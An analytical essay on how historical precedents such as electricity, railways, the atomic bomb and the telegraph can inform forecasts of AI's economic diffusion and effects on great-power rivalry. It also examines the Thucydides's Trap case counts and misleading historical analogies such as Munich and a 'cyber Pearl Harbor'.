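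With only electricity and computers, the average is 49 years and the two cases differ by just two years, which looks like a consistent pattern. Adding steam raises the average to 60 years, while adding railways instead lowers it to 39. With all four, the average is 50 years but the range is 61, so a forecaster who used only the first two cases would be far too confident.

The choice of dates matters as much as which technologies belong to the class. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era in 1894 and the era of information technology in 1971, the year of the first commercial microprocessor. From those dates, the delays are 25 and 24 years, about half as long. The delay for steam also varies. The Economist's *The AI boom* measures it to when steam overtook water as a source of power, which happened in the 1830s in Britain and the 1860s in the United States.

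Railways may not belong in the table. I have no productivity surge to enter for them, only data on track, and Robert Fogel concluded in his 1964 study of American railways that they made no overwhelming contribution to what the economy could produce.

### Does a slowdown always come before a surge?

Many AI forecasts assume that productivity will stagnate while companies spend money on reorganising, then rise sharply. Economists built this pattern into their early models of general-purpose technologies to explain the disappointing productivity figures of the 1980s. According to Bekar and colleagues, those models assumed that only one such technology is in use at a time, and that everyone recognises it on arrival and can foresee its value over its whole life. None of these assumptions held for electricity or computers.

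Carlaw and Lipsey dropped these assumptions in a 2011 model. In it, several technologies overlap, nobody can foresee how each will develop, and some fail. In repeated simulations, the arrival of a new technology was not consistently linked to a slowdown or a surge. One technology might be rising while another was fading, and the two effects often cancelled out. But growth eventually stopped without new technologies.

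The historical record is also mixed. Bekar and colleagues find no clear slowdown followed by a surge for railways, iron steamships, lasers or biotechnology. Jovanovic and Rousseau find this pattern for electricity and information technology, with a stronger slowdown for information technology. The pattern therefore appears in two of the six cases, and Ristuccia and Solomou dispute one of those two.

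The length of the delay seems to depend on how much else has to change and how long the old equipment lasts. Shops, hospitals and telephone companies could fit lasers into what they already did, whereas electricity needed new factories. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half will still have the old layout after 20 years. With equipment that lasts eight years, it takes only four years to replace half.

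### Do newer technologies spread faster?

There is much more evidence on how long technologies take to reach different countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies, falling from more than a century for steam and motor ships to under twenty years for personal computers.

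The trend is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. The data end in the early 2000s, so a technology from the 1970s can't have a recorded lag of more than about thirty years, and a recent invention that was spreading slowly might have been left out. The similarity between the 45 years and David's four decades is a coincidence. Comin and Hobijn estimate when a technology arrives in a country, whereas David asked when factories in a country that already had it became more productive.

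In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), Comin and Martí Mestieri distinguished when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively it is used there. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in arrival dates but widened in intensity of use. A poor country now gets its first computers or mobile phones soon after a rich one, but it may still use far fewer per person.

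Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, argue that adoption depends on the particular benefits each technology offers as well as on its costs, using the internet and AI as examples. Two technologies that are equally hard to install may spread at different speeds because one solves a more urgent problem.

### Is AI a general-purpose technology?

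AI seems to meet the definition. In *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?* (2023), Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis compared emerging technologies using American online job advertisements. They judged machine learning and related data tools relatively likely to qualify, partly because employers in many industries sought those skills.

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues, estimated that a language model alone could make about 15 per cent of American workers' tasks significantly faster at the same quality. With additional software built around the model, the share rose to between 47 and 56 per cent. These estimates are judgements about what is possible, based on much weaker models than today's. But the difference between the two figures is what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory predicts, since most of the value depends on inventions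 that other people have yet to make.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. This 750-fold fall is far larger than the 47-fold fall that the average rate would give over 18 months.

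Use is growing more gradually. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (*Fortune*, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used AI, and more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily.

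To compare these figures with the history of electricity, a forecaster has to separate three stages.

| | Electricity in American factories | AI in American businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Available | First central power stations, 1882 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| In use | Under 5 per cent of mechanical power in 1899, just over 50 per cent in 1919 | A quarter of businesses in late 2026 |
| Work reorganised | Unit drive and new layouts, 1920s | No agreed measure |

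AI appears to be well ahead of electricity at the second stage, but the figures measure different things. A business counts as using AI if it uses any at all. By that standard, a steam-powered mill with a few electric lamps would have counted as using electricity. The delay that David described concerns the third stage.

Evidence about reorganisation is thin. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. One would expect this if companies had added AI to old ways of working, as early factory owners added motors to old shafts. One would also expect it if competition had forced companies to pass the gains on to customers, or if AI had saved less than they had hoped.

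Cheaper AI may shorten the third stage as well as the first two. Falling electricity prices helped prompt companies to build new factories, so the obstacles had included price as well as the old plant. A company that reorganises its paperwork around AI may not need a new building. It still has to change jobs, rules and habits, and a 13-fold fall in price does little to speed that up. But AI might do some of this work itself, which no earlier technology in these tables could.

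### What a forecaster can take from the class

The four-decade figure has the weakest support of anything in this literature. It is based on the history of American factories, with some confirmation from the history of computers, and choosing a different starting date halves it. Ding and Dafoe's suggestion that AI's gestation could last until around the 2050s depends heavily on this figure. The pattern of slowdown and surge is hardly better supported, so a defence ministry should not treat flat productivity figures as a sign that a surge is coming.

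There is much better evidence that the largest gains come after people redesign their work. Steam, electricity and computers all fit this pattern in several countries. Lasers help to confirm the reason, because they needed little redesign and caused little disruption. An army that buys AI for its existing headquarters is like a factory owner who installed a large electric motor without reorganizing the factory. For a forecaster, changes in staffing, supply and command would be a better sign than the purchase of AI that an army's strength is about to grow.

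The evidence that the lag in arrival has shrunk and the gap in use has widened also covers many technologies and countries. Both trends bear on whether AI will widen or narrow gaps between states. Horowitz's scenario of rapid copying fits the shrinking lag, and Ding and Dafoe's expectation of a lasting advantage fits the widening gap in use. But Comin and Mestieri compared rich countries with poor ones, so their result is a better guide to the gap between the United States and a poor state than to its gap with China.

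## Which features of AI match which precedent

A forecaster can take one past effect, find the feature of the technology that caused it, and check whether AI has that feature. The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years because the Soviet Union could copy the bomb, so a forecast of how long an AI lead will last should start from how quickly rivals can copy AI. The forecaster does not have to decide which old technology AI resembles as a whole, because AI can match the bomb on one feature and the telegraph on another.

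In *Technological change and international relations* (2019), Drezner sorts technologies by how far the state drives the innovation and how high the fixed costs are. The space programme and the atomic bomb were public and expensive. Early electric power was mostly private, and cheap enough for a single factory. Britain's railways were private but expensive, while the overland telegraph in most of Europe was fairly cheap and run by the state. Drezner adds that every new technology creates winners and losers, who then want different things from their governments. So a technology can move from one group to another as its effects become clear.

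Two features are too few for questions about crises and treaties. The table adds four more and lists the forecast questions each one is relevant to.

| Feature | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Railways | Telegraph | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Mostly companies | Governments | Companies in Britain, often the state in Prussia | Companies in the US, the state in most of Europe | 2, 5 |
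| Cost of the leading edge | Low for a factory, high for a national grid | Very high | High | Low on land, high under oceans | 2 |
| Copying | Easy to buy, slow to use well | Hard | Easy to buy, slow to use well | Easy | 2, 3 |
| What rivals can see | Power stations, but few military uses | Tests, but not always the factories | Track, but not war plans | Wires, but not messages | 4, 5 |
| Attack or defence | No clear effect | Attack, though retaliation deters it | Mostly defence, on Lieber's reading | No clear effect | 3, 4 |
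| Improvement | Steady for decades | Very fast until the 1950s | Steady for decades | Fast at first | 1, 5 |

### Who controls AI

At the start of 2026 AI still looked like electricity in this respect, because American companies owned the leading models and mostly chose when to release them. On 2 June President Trump signed an order stating that it created no mandatory licence for new models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a secret letter that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic ten days later, telling it to block foreign nationals, wherever they were, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone and restored them on 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government cleared a broad launch in July.

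*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The government has not published the framework behind it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, is openly hostile to the administration, but it quotes OpenAI's own announcement, which confirms that the company limited its launch because the government asked. There is less evidence of a settled policy, since Lawfare noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities.

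This is still far from the Manhattan Project, whose factories the government paid for and directed. The British railways in August 1914 are a closer match, because the government took control of the lines under an 1871 law while the shareholders kept their property. For Question 2, the change weakens Horowitz's case for narrowing gaps, which assumes that companies will sell their technology abroad. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said such a withdrawal "can happen with overreliance on certain models". For Question 5, the change helps a little, because a government that can stop a release can keep a promise to do so, though it may not be able to stop research inside the laboratories.

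### What the leading edge costs

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a unit. The site is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power.

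Other measures give very different gaps. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of all data centres at 56 gigawatts in the United States and 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two. The gap in AI computing is probably wider, because those figures include ordinary data centres and Huawei's chips do less work for each unit of power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. But Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips that they smuggled in or rented abroad. The American lead in AI computing is therefore probably well above two and below 25.

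On any of these figures, only a few states or very rich companies can afford to lead. In this respect AI is more like the bomb than the dynamo, though private investors are paying for it, as they did for British railways. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

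The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so last year's best model quickly becomes much cheaper to match. AI is therefore like the atomic bomb for a state that wants to lead, but more like electricity for a state that can wait. Whether gaps between armed forces widen depends on how many military jobs need the newest model.

### How quickly others can copy it

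An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares each such model's release date with the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
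| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best of them, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

Three months is probably too low for military purposes. Raschka points out that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a lag about twice as long in hacking, which matters more to armed forces than a general score. Raschka also uses a single index for the whole period, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of tests for every year, because each test reflects what mattered when it was written. Still, even seven months is a small fraction of the four years the Soviet bomb took.

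The lag has both grown and shrunk since 2024, and forecasts of it have not done well. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but the best downloadable Chinese model was still about three months behind at the end of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can do, and puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. Task length is doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both rates continued. Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, from the same autumn, instead predicts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine, as Washington and the laboratories act against smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' answers to train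 Chinese ones.

Downloading a model is also easier than building the next one. A state that relies on downloads would fall behind if publishers stopped releasing models, much as a country that bought British locomotives still needed its own engineers to develop better ones. A short lag makes preventive war less tempting (Question 3) but makes AI harder to control by treaty (Question 5). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so no later treaty can recall it.

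### What a rival can see

Cottier and Bye worked largely from satellite pictures. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings at Horinger, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computers. They left out the northern part of the site, which had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Coloured "ghosts" around the fans in one picture suggested that the blades were turning. To convert power into computing capacity, they had to estimate which chips were inside, partly from Huawei's sales.

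Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. That is precise enough to show that Horinger is far smaller, but a rival could double the site's computing power without leaving the range. The uncertainty is greater for China as a whole. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

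Satellites reveal even less about what the computers are doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information, which it could get from, for example, a rule that makes sellers identify their customers. AI therefore resembles the railway in that its infrastructure is visible, and the telegraph in that what passes through it is secret. Satellites could roughly check a treaty limit on the size of data centres, but a limit on what states train in them would need inspectors. In a crisis, false alarms are likely because states can see a rival's data centres but not what they are being used for.

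### Attack first, defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides spend more, even if the technology stays the same. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the Germans went round it.

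In one model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at several points along a front. The defender does not know which it will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates. Suppose there are ten points, each with room for 10,000 soldiers a side, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it meets. If both sides have 20,000 troops, the defender has 2,000 at each point. The attacker sends 10,000 to each of two points, loses 4,000 at each, and gets 12,000 through. If both sides have 50,000, the defender has 5,000 at each point and no attackers get through.

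Software flaws follow the same pattern. An attacker wants flaws that the defender has not yet found and repaired. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender finds and repairs D, independently and at random, then the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. With 100 flaws, that is 9 when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, 9 when each finds 90, and none when both find them all. If both sides' tools improve equally, the attacker benefits until each side can find half the flaws, and the defender benefits after that.

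Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions under which growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. The defender wins at any point it fully covers; it can eventually cover every point; until then, the attacker can find gaps; and the attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors miss and get in one another's way. If there is one interceptor for each missile and each works 80 per cent of the time, an average of two missiles in an attack of 10 get through, and 20 in an attack of 100, so more missiles hit as both sides spend more. It is unclear whether drone swarms would fail the condition too, since defending drones can hover and coordinate.

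AI fits the argument well because software is easy to copy, so both sides can quickly do much more of what they already do. Nobody knows where AI now stands on the curve, because nobody can count the remaining flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the short-term effect was ambiguous. Automated tools may find the same flaws for both sides, which helps the defender: if each side finds the same 50, the attacker has none left instead of 25. The lag that Barry measured may also help, if defenders can use the best closed models for half a year before attackers can download equally good ones. In the attacker's favour, real organisations can take months to install a repair, whereas the model treats a flaw as repaired once the defender finds it. Programmers also keep adding new flaws.

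Even knowing whether AI favours attack or defence would not be enough to estimate the chance of war. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed balance and that a defensive weapon, such as a missile shield, can be very destabilising. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence is much easier and worst when attack has a moderate advantage. In that middle case, states need large forces to deter each other, and any war is large. When attack is very easy, the model predicts that wars are likely but smaller and quicker. If AI in cyberspace shifts from helping attackers to helping defenders, conditions could worsen before they improve.

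### How fast it improves

In 1858 the first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. The cable of 1866 carried about eight words a minute, nearly 80 times as fast, which is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. The hydrogen device that the United States tested in 1952 was roughly 700 times as powerful as the 1945 Hiroshima bomb, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, the length of task that closed AI models can complete grows faster than either, at about 4.5-fold a year.

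AI differs most from its precedents in how fast it improves, but the units are not comparable. A bomb 700 times as powerful did not give the United States 700 times the influence, and AI that handles longer tasks need not make armies stronger. Fast improvement is therefore weak evidence on Question 1. It bears more directly on Question 5, because a treaty that defines dangerous models by today's tests will soon cover ordinary ones. It also makes a short copying lag more serious, because by Mozilla's figures a model 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

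### Too many features and too few cases

The method is weakest at deciding which feature caused the past effect. The atomic bomb belonged to the state, was very expensive, depended on secrecy, had one main military use and arrived during a world war. Any of these could explain its sudden effect, and AI shares only some of them. Germany's V-2 rocket was also a secret and very expensive state project of the same war, but it did not change the outcome, so state control, cost and secrecy were not enough to produce such an effect. Ding and Dafoe used Russia's submarines in the same way, to separate the effect of electricity's wide range of uses from that of Russian poverty.

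With four precedents, a feature can easily fit by chance. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be present or absent in each technology, whatever that technology's effect. The chance that one feature matches a yes-or-no outcome in all four is 1 in 16, or 1 in 8 if the forecaster will accept either direction, for example "expensive technologies widen gaps" or "cheap technologies widen gaps". A forecaster who tries six unrelated features then has a 55 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect fit, which rises to 93 per cent with twenty features.

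World politics may also shape AI's features, as Herrera found with railways and the atomic bomb. *Technological change and the international system* (2021) finds that states adopt technology faster when power is less concentrated among them, and that changes in concentration come before changes in adoption. If AI resembles the technology of 1914 in its fast improvement or state control, the resemblance may therefore reflect rivalry between states more than AI itself.

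A forecaster can limit this freedom by writing down a single feature for each question, and its direction, before looking at AI. This brings the chance of an accidental fit back to 1 in 16. The reason for choosing the feature should also hold for a technology that did not suggest it, such as radar or poison gas.

A forecaster also needs to fix the measure and the threshold in advance, because choosing the measure afterwards could allow either answer. For example, one rule might count the leading edge as concentrated if the first country has ten times the computing power of the second. The United States fails that test on Everlyn and colleagues' figures for all data centres, but passes if the comparison is between the two countries' largest sites or between the output of Nvidia and Huawei. By contrast, a rule that counts copying as easy if the lag is under a year gives the same answer on Raschka's,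 Barry's and Mozilla's figures, so that match deserves more confidence.

Each match between AI and a precedent needs a date and a result that would overturn it, such as open-weight models falling more than a year behind the best closed models. A forecaster who described AI as "private companies, free to release" on 1 June 2026 would have had to revise that entry by the end of the month.

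## How selective use of history has misled forecasts of war and power

A forecaster who counts past cases has to decide which ones to count. The best-known count in the debate about war between the United States and China comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. He argues that war is the usual result when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, and he puts the rate at 75 per cent. He calls this pattern Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who thought that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. According to de Guzman's *‘Thucydides’ Trap’* (2026), Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could overcome it. Anyone estimating how AI might change the chance of a great-power war needs a starting rate, and Allison's is probably the one that officials have heard.

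### Sixteen rivalries and twelve wars

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's team, lists 16 rivalries since the late fifteenth century, 12 of which led to war. The four exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the 1490s, Britain and the United States around 1900, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Britain and France facing a reunified Germany since the 1990s.

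According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team found these cases by reading broad histories, such as those of Paul Kennedy and A. J. P. Taylor, and noting the rivalries they described between rising and ruling powers. It used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. The team counted a rivalry as a war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people in a year. It did not measure power, because scholars have no agreed way to do so. The team tried to include every case since 1500, and argues that the usual concerns about a biased sample therefore don't apply.

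That argument works only if the histories mention every case. Historians write long chapters about rivalries that ended in war and much less about one country peacefully overtaking another, so a search through general histories will tend to find wars. The team did not always lean towards counting wars, though. It excluded the 1475–1479 war between Portugal and Castile as a dispute over who should inherit Castile. Including it would have raised the total to 13.

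Critics have focused on the definitions. A replication study at New York University found that the project never formally defined "ruling power" or "rising power". This matters because the project's list treats the Hapsburgs as the rising power against France from 1519 but as the ruling power against the Ottomans from 1526.

In RSIS's *Thucydides’ Trap* (2019), the political scientist Steve Chan objects to omissions from the list of cases. The list includes Sweden's challenge to the Hapsburgs but omits Prussia's challenge to Austria, which led to war in 1866. It includes Germany's peaceful overtaking of Britain and France, but not China's overtaking of Britain, France, Russia and Japan, or Japan's earlier overtaking of Britain, France and the Soviet Union. Chan mistakenly says that the list also omits the Crimean War, which is the outcome of the eighth case.

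Allison's list of cases has also changed. MacDougall (2017), reviewing Allison's *Destined for War*, notes that Allison cited 11 wars in 15 cases starting in 2012, and 12 in 16 starting in 2015. Between a 2015 article and the 2017 book, one peaceful case replaced another, so the totals stayed the same.

Almost all the cases are European or involve a European power. In *Beyond Power Transitions*, Ma and Kang examine 1,500 years of East Asian history and find that nearly every change of regime before the twentieth century began with a challenge from inside the country. Introducing an interview with Kang, ChinaTalk wrote that medieval Europe suffered near-constant war while East Asia had more peace between its great powers. That comparison also depends on which powers are counted, since China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan fought one another fairly rarely, but the Mongols and the Manchus both conquered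 China. Patrick Porter, writing in 2022 for HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, disagrees with Kang and argues that the trap exists in Asia too.

Allison's own claims vary in strength. In the Belfer Center's *The Thucydides Trap*, his 2015 article for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not", though not inevitable. In an appendix to the book, quoted in Hanania's *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, he agrees that his list is too small to support general laws and says he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not supply data for statisticians. That is a reasonable defence of the list as a warning, but "more likely than not" is a claim about probability, which needs the kind of data he says he was not collecting.

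### Recounting the wars

The effect of these objections is easier to judge after recounting the cases under explicit rules.

| Rule | Wars | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Only rivalries after 1815 | 6 | 9 | 67% |
| Published list plus the 14 further candidates on the project's website in 2017 | 19 | 30 | 63% |
| Chan's omissions added, and every pair of states counted separately | 17 | 29 | 59% |
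| Only rivalries since 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0% |

The rate in the fourth row depends on how cases are grouped. The Belfer Center counts Germany's overtaking of Britain and France as one case, so adding seven peaceful pairs from Chan without splitting the center's own groups would exaggerate their effect. If Chan's cases are grouped the same way, they add one war and two peaceful transitions, and the rate of war is 13 in 19, or 68 per cent.

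Most of the objections therefore lower the rate of war without overturning the claim that these rivalries usually led to it. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), who surveyed several major studies of great-power transitions since 1500, also found that the vast majority involved a war. The result changes completely only if nuclear weapons make the period since 1945 a separate reference class. MacDougall notes that Allison calls war between modern great powers madness because of those weapons, and asks whether we must then discount precedents from before they existed. The two cases since 1945, both peaceful, are too few to decide this, because even if the true rate of war were still 60 per cent, two peaceful outcomes in a row would happen about one time in six.

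The 75 per cent rate also doesn't refer to a fixed period. The Hapsburg–Ottoman case alone covers 173 years, from 1526 to 1699. Two states with a 1 per cent chance of going to war each year have an 82 per cent chance of at least one war in 173 years, but only a 22 per cent chance in 25. A government that treats 75 per cent as the chance of war in the next few decades is using a figure that partly reflects how long some of the rivalries lasted.

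The list also contains only power transitions, so it can't be used to test whether transitions make war more likely. European great powers before 1815 often fought one another when neither was overtaking the other. If such pairs went to war as often as pairs in transition, then the transitions did not add to the danger.

Wan (2026), in *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap*, argues that alliances drag states into wars they would not have chosen, an explanation that fits the same cases equally well. He finds that nine of the ten rivalries with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. This is weak evidence too. If alliances made no difference and the four peaceful cases fell at random among the 16, there would still be a 12 per cent chance that at most one of them would be among the ten rivalries with alliances.

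Belief in the trap might itself make war more likely. In an *H-Diplo* discussion of Chan's book on the subject (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), Jonathan DiCicco reports Chan's fear that analysts who keep describing power transitions as dangerous will influence how leaders handle them. Historians have studied for half a century whether leaders act on historical comparisons.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

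The historian Ernest May examined American foreign policy from the Second World War to Vietnam in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973). He concluded that officials are often influenced by what they think history teaches but usually use history badly. They seize on the first comparison that comes to mind, without looking for others or asking where it might mislead them.

His clearest example is the Korean War. American military planners had decided in the late 1940s that South Korea was not worth a major commitment, and in January 1950 the secretary of state left it outside the line that the United States would automatically defend. When North Korea invaded in June, President Truman sent troops within a week. He later wrote that on the flight back to Washington he had thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where the democracies had failed to stop aggression in the 1930s. South Korea's military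 value had not changed in those months, but Truman was now comparing the invasion to the aggression of the 1930s.

As a remedy, May had his students list at least six entries in each of two columns, "Similar" and "Different". Allison describes this exercise in his 2015 article, just before arguing that his 16 cases have something powerful in common.

Officials may also choose an analogy to sell a decision they have already made. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested this possibility in *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of how Lyndon Johnson's government decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. He used interviews and records of private meetings, where officials had less reason to perform for the public. According to Khong, an analogy can help a leader define the situation, judge the stakes, find possible responses, estimate their chances of success, decide whether they are morally right,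 and see their dangers.

Korea was the most influential comparison. It suggested that a communist north was attacking its southern neighbour, that American troops could stop it, and that a heavy attack on the north might bring in China, as had happened in late 1950. Khong argues that this comparison explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a growing ground force. A desire to look tough would explain intervention but not why he rejected much heavier bombing. Officials used Munich, the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia, mainly to judge how much was at stake.

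George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred the precedent of Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had besieged and defeated the French army in 1954. He feared that the United States would fail for similar reasons. He also pointed out that South Korea had had a functioning government and faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had neither a stable government nor a clear front line. He did not persuade his colleagues, and in July 1965 Johnson raised the number of troops from 75,000 to 125,000. North Vietnam won the war ten years later.

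Khong's evidence strongly suggests that analogies influenced officials' decisions and didn't just justify them. It does not show how often analogies mislead, because he studied a single war that the United States lost. Officials may reason in the same way before decisions that turn out well. The Korean comparison may even have been right about China, which sent many support troops to North Vietnam but never joined the ground war in the south. Ball's forecast was better than his colleagues', but it also relied on one case. It was more useful that he wrote down where the popular comparison failed.

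### The bomber and the knock-out blow

Between the world wars, many people expected bombing to decide the next war almost immediately. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that attacks on cities would break civilians' will before armies could finish mobilising. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through".

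By the late 1930s, British planners expected that a German air offensive lasting sixty days could kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. They assumed about 50 casualties per ton of bombs, a rate they took from German raids on London in 1917 and 1918. Over the whole First World War, however, German airships and aircraft dropped about 300 tons on Britain and killed or injured about 4,800 people, or 16 per ton. At that rate, the 36,000 tons of bombs implied by the planners' forecast would cause about 580,000 casualties instead of 1.8 million.

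Germany dropped roughly that tonnage on Britain between September 1940 and May 1941, and killed a little over 40,000 people. That is about one death per ton, whereas the planners had expected almost 17. Their choice of raids made the forecast about three times too high. Most of the remaining error came from basing the forecast on London in 1917, when people had no shelters and little warning, although by 1940 they had shelters and were warned of raids. Radar, which Britain first demonstrated in 1935, also helped fighters find the bombers.

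Bombing did not end the war quickly either. Britain fought on, and although Allied bombing killed several hundred thousand German civilians, Germany surrendered only after enemy armies had occupied most of the country. Bombing was not the only pressure on the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries Douhet's supporters can cite. German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands when it gave up within a day of the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, and Japan had lost most of its navy and its empire's sea routes before the atomic bombs fell in 1945.

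The forecast was wrong, but fear of a sudden blow from the air was one reason Britain was reluctant to fight over Czechoslovakia in 1938. American leaders later used the resulting Munich agreement as the precedent for judging what was at stake in Vietnam.

### A cyber Pearl Harbor

Warnings of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" go back at least to 1991, when the security writer Winn Schwartau used the phrase before a congressional committee. The US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, gave the best-known version in October 2012. He said that a hostile state or extremist group could derail trains, contaminate water supplies or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country, and that several such attacks together could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He also compared the situation to the months before 11 September 2001. The recent attacks he cited were much milder, and included some that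 had slowed American banks' websites and one that had disabled about 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company.

Cyberattacks have since caused serious damage. In December 2015 hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that the American and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine around the world and cost companies an estimated $10 billion. But no known cyberattack has killed people on the scale of Pearl Harbor, where about 2,400 Americans died. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it disrupted a satellite network at the start and then relied mainly on missiles and artillery.

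The political scientist Thomas Rid had proposed different precedents in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), where he argued that cyberattacks are modern forms of sabotage, espionage and subversion. Those precedents suggest frequent, costly and often secret operations that rarely kill anyone, which is a fair description of the years that followed.

Panetta's warning could still come true, because it had no date. It may also have helped to prevent the attack it described, by persuading companies and governments to spend more on defence. After 35 years without such an attack, the chance of at least one in the next ten is 10/46, or about 22 per cent, by a simple rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events that have not yet happened. The rule assumes that nothing else is known and that conditions stay the same. Conditions will probably change, because AI is changing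 both attack and defence.

### What Ivan Bloch got right

Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway builder, published six volumes on the future of war in 1898. He used data on rifles, artillery, finance and food supplies, and the record of recent wars. At Plevna in 1877, for example, Turkish troops behind earthworks had held off a larger Russian and Romanian army for almost five months. New rifles fired faster and further, and smokeless powder made the men firing them harder to see.

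Bloch concluded that soldiers in the next great war would all dig trenches and that attacks across open ground would fail with terrible casualties. He expected armies of millions to settle into a stalemate, and the war to be decided by which society starved or went bankrupt first. Few forecasts have described a war's fighting so well sixteen years in advance.

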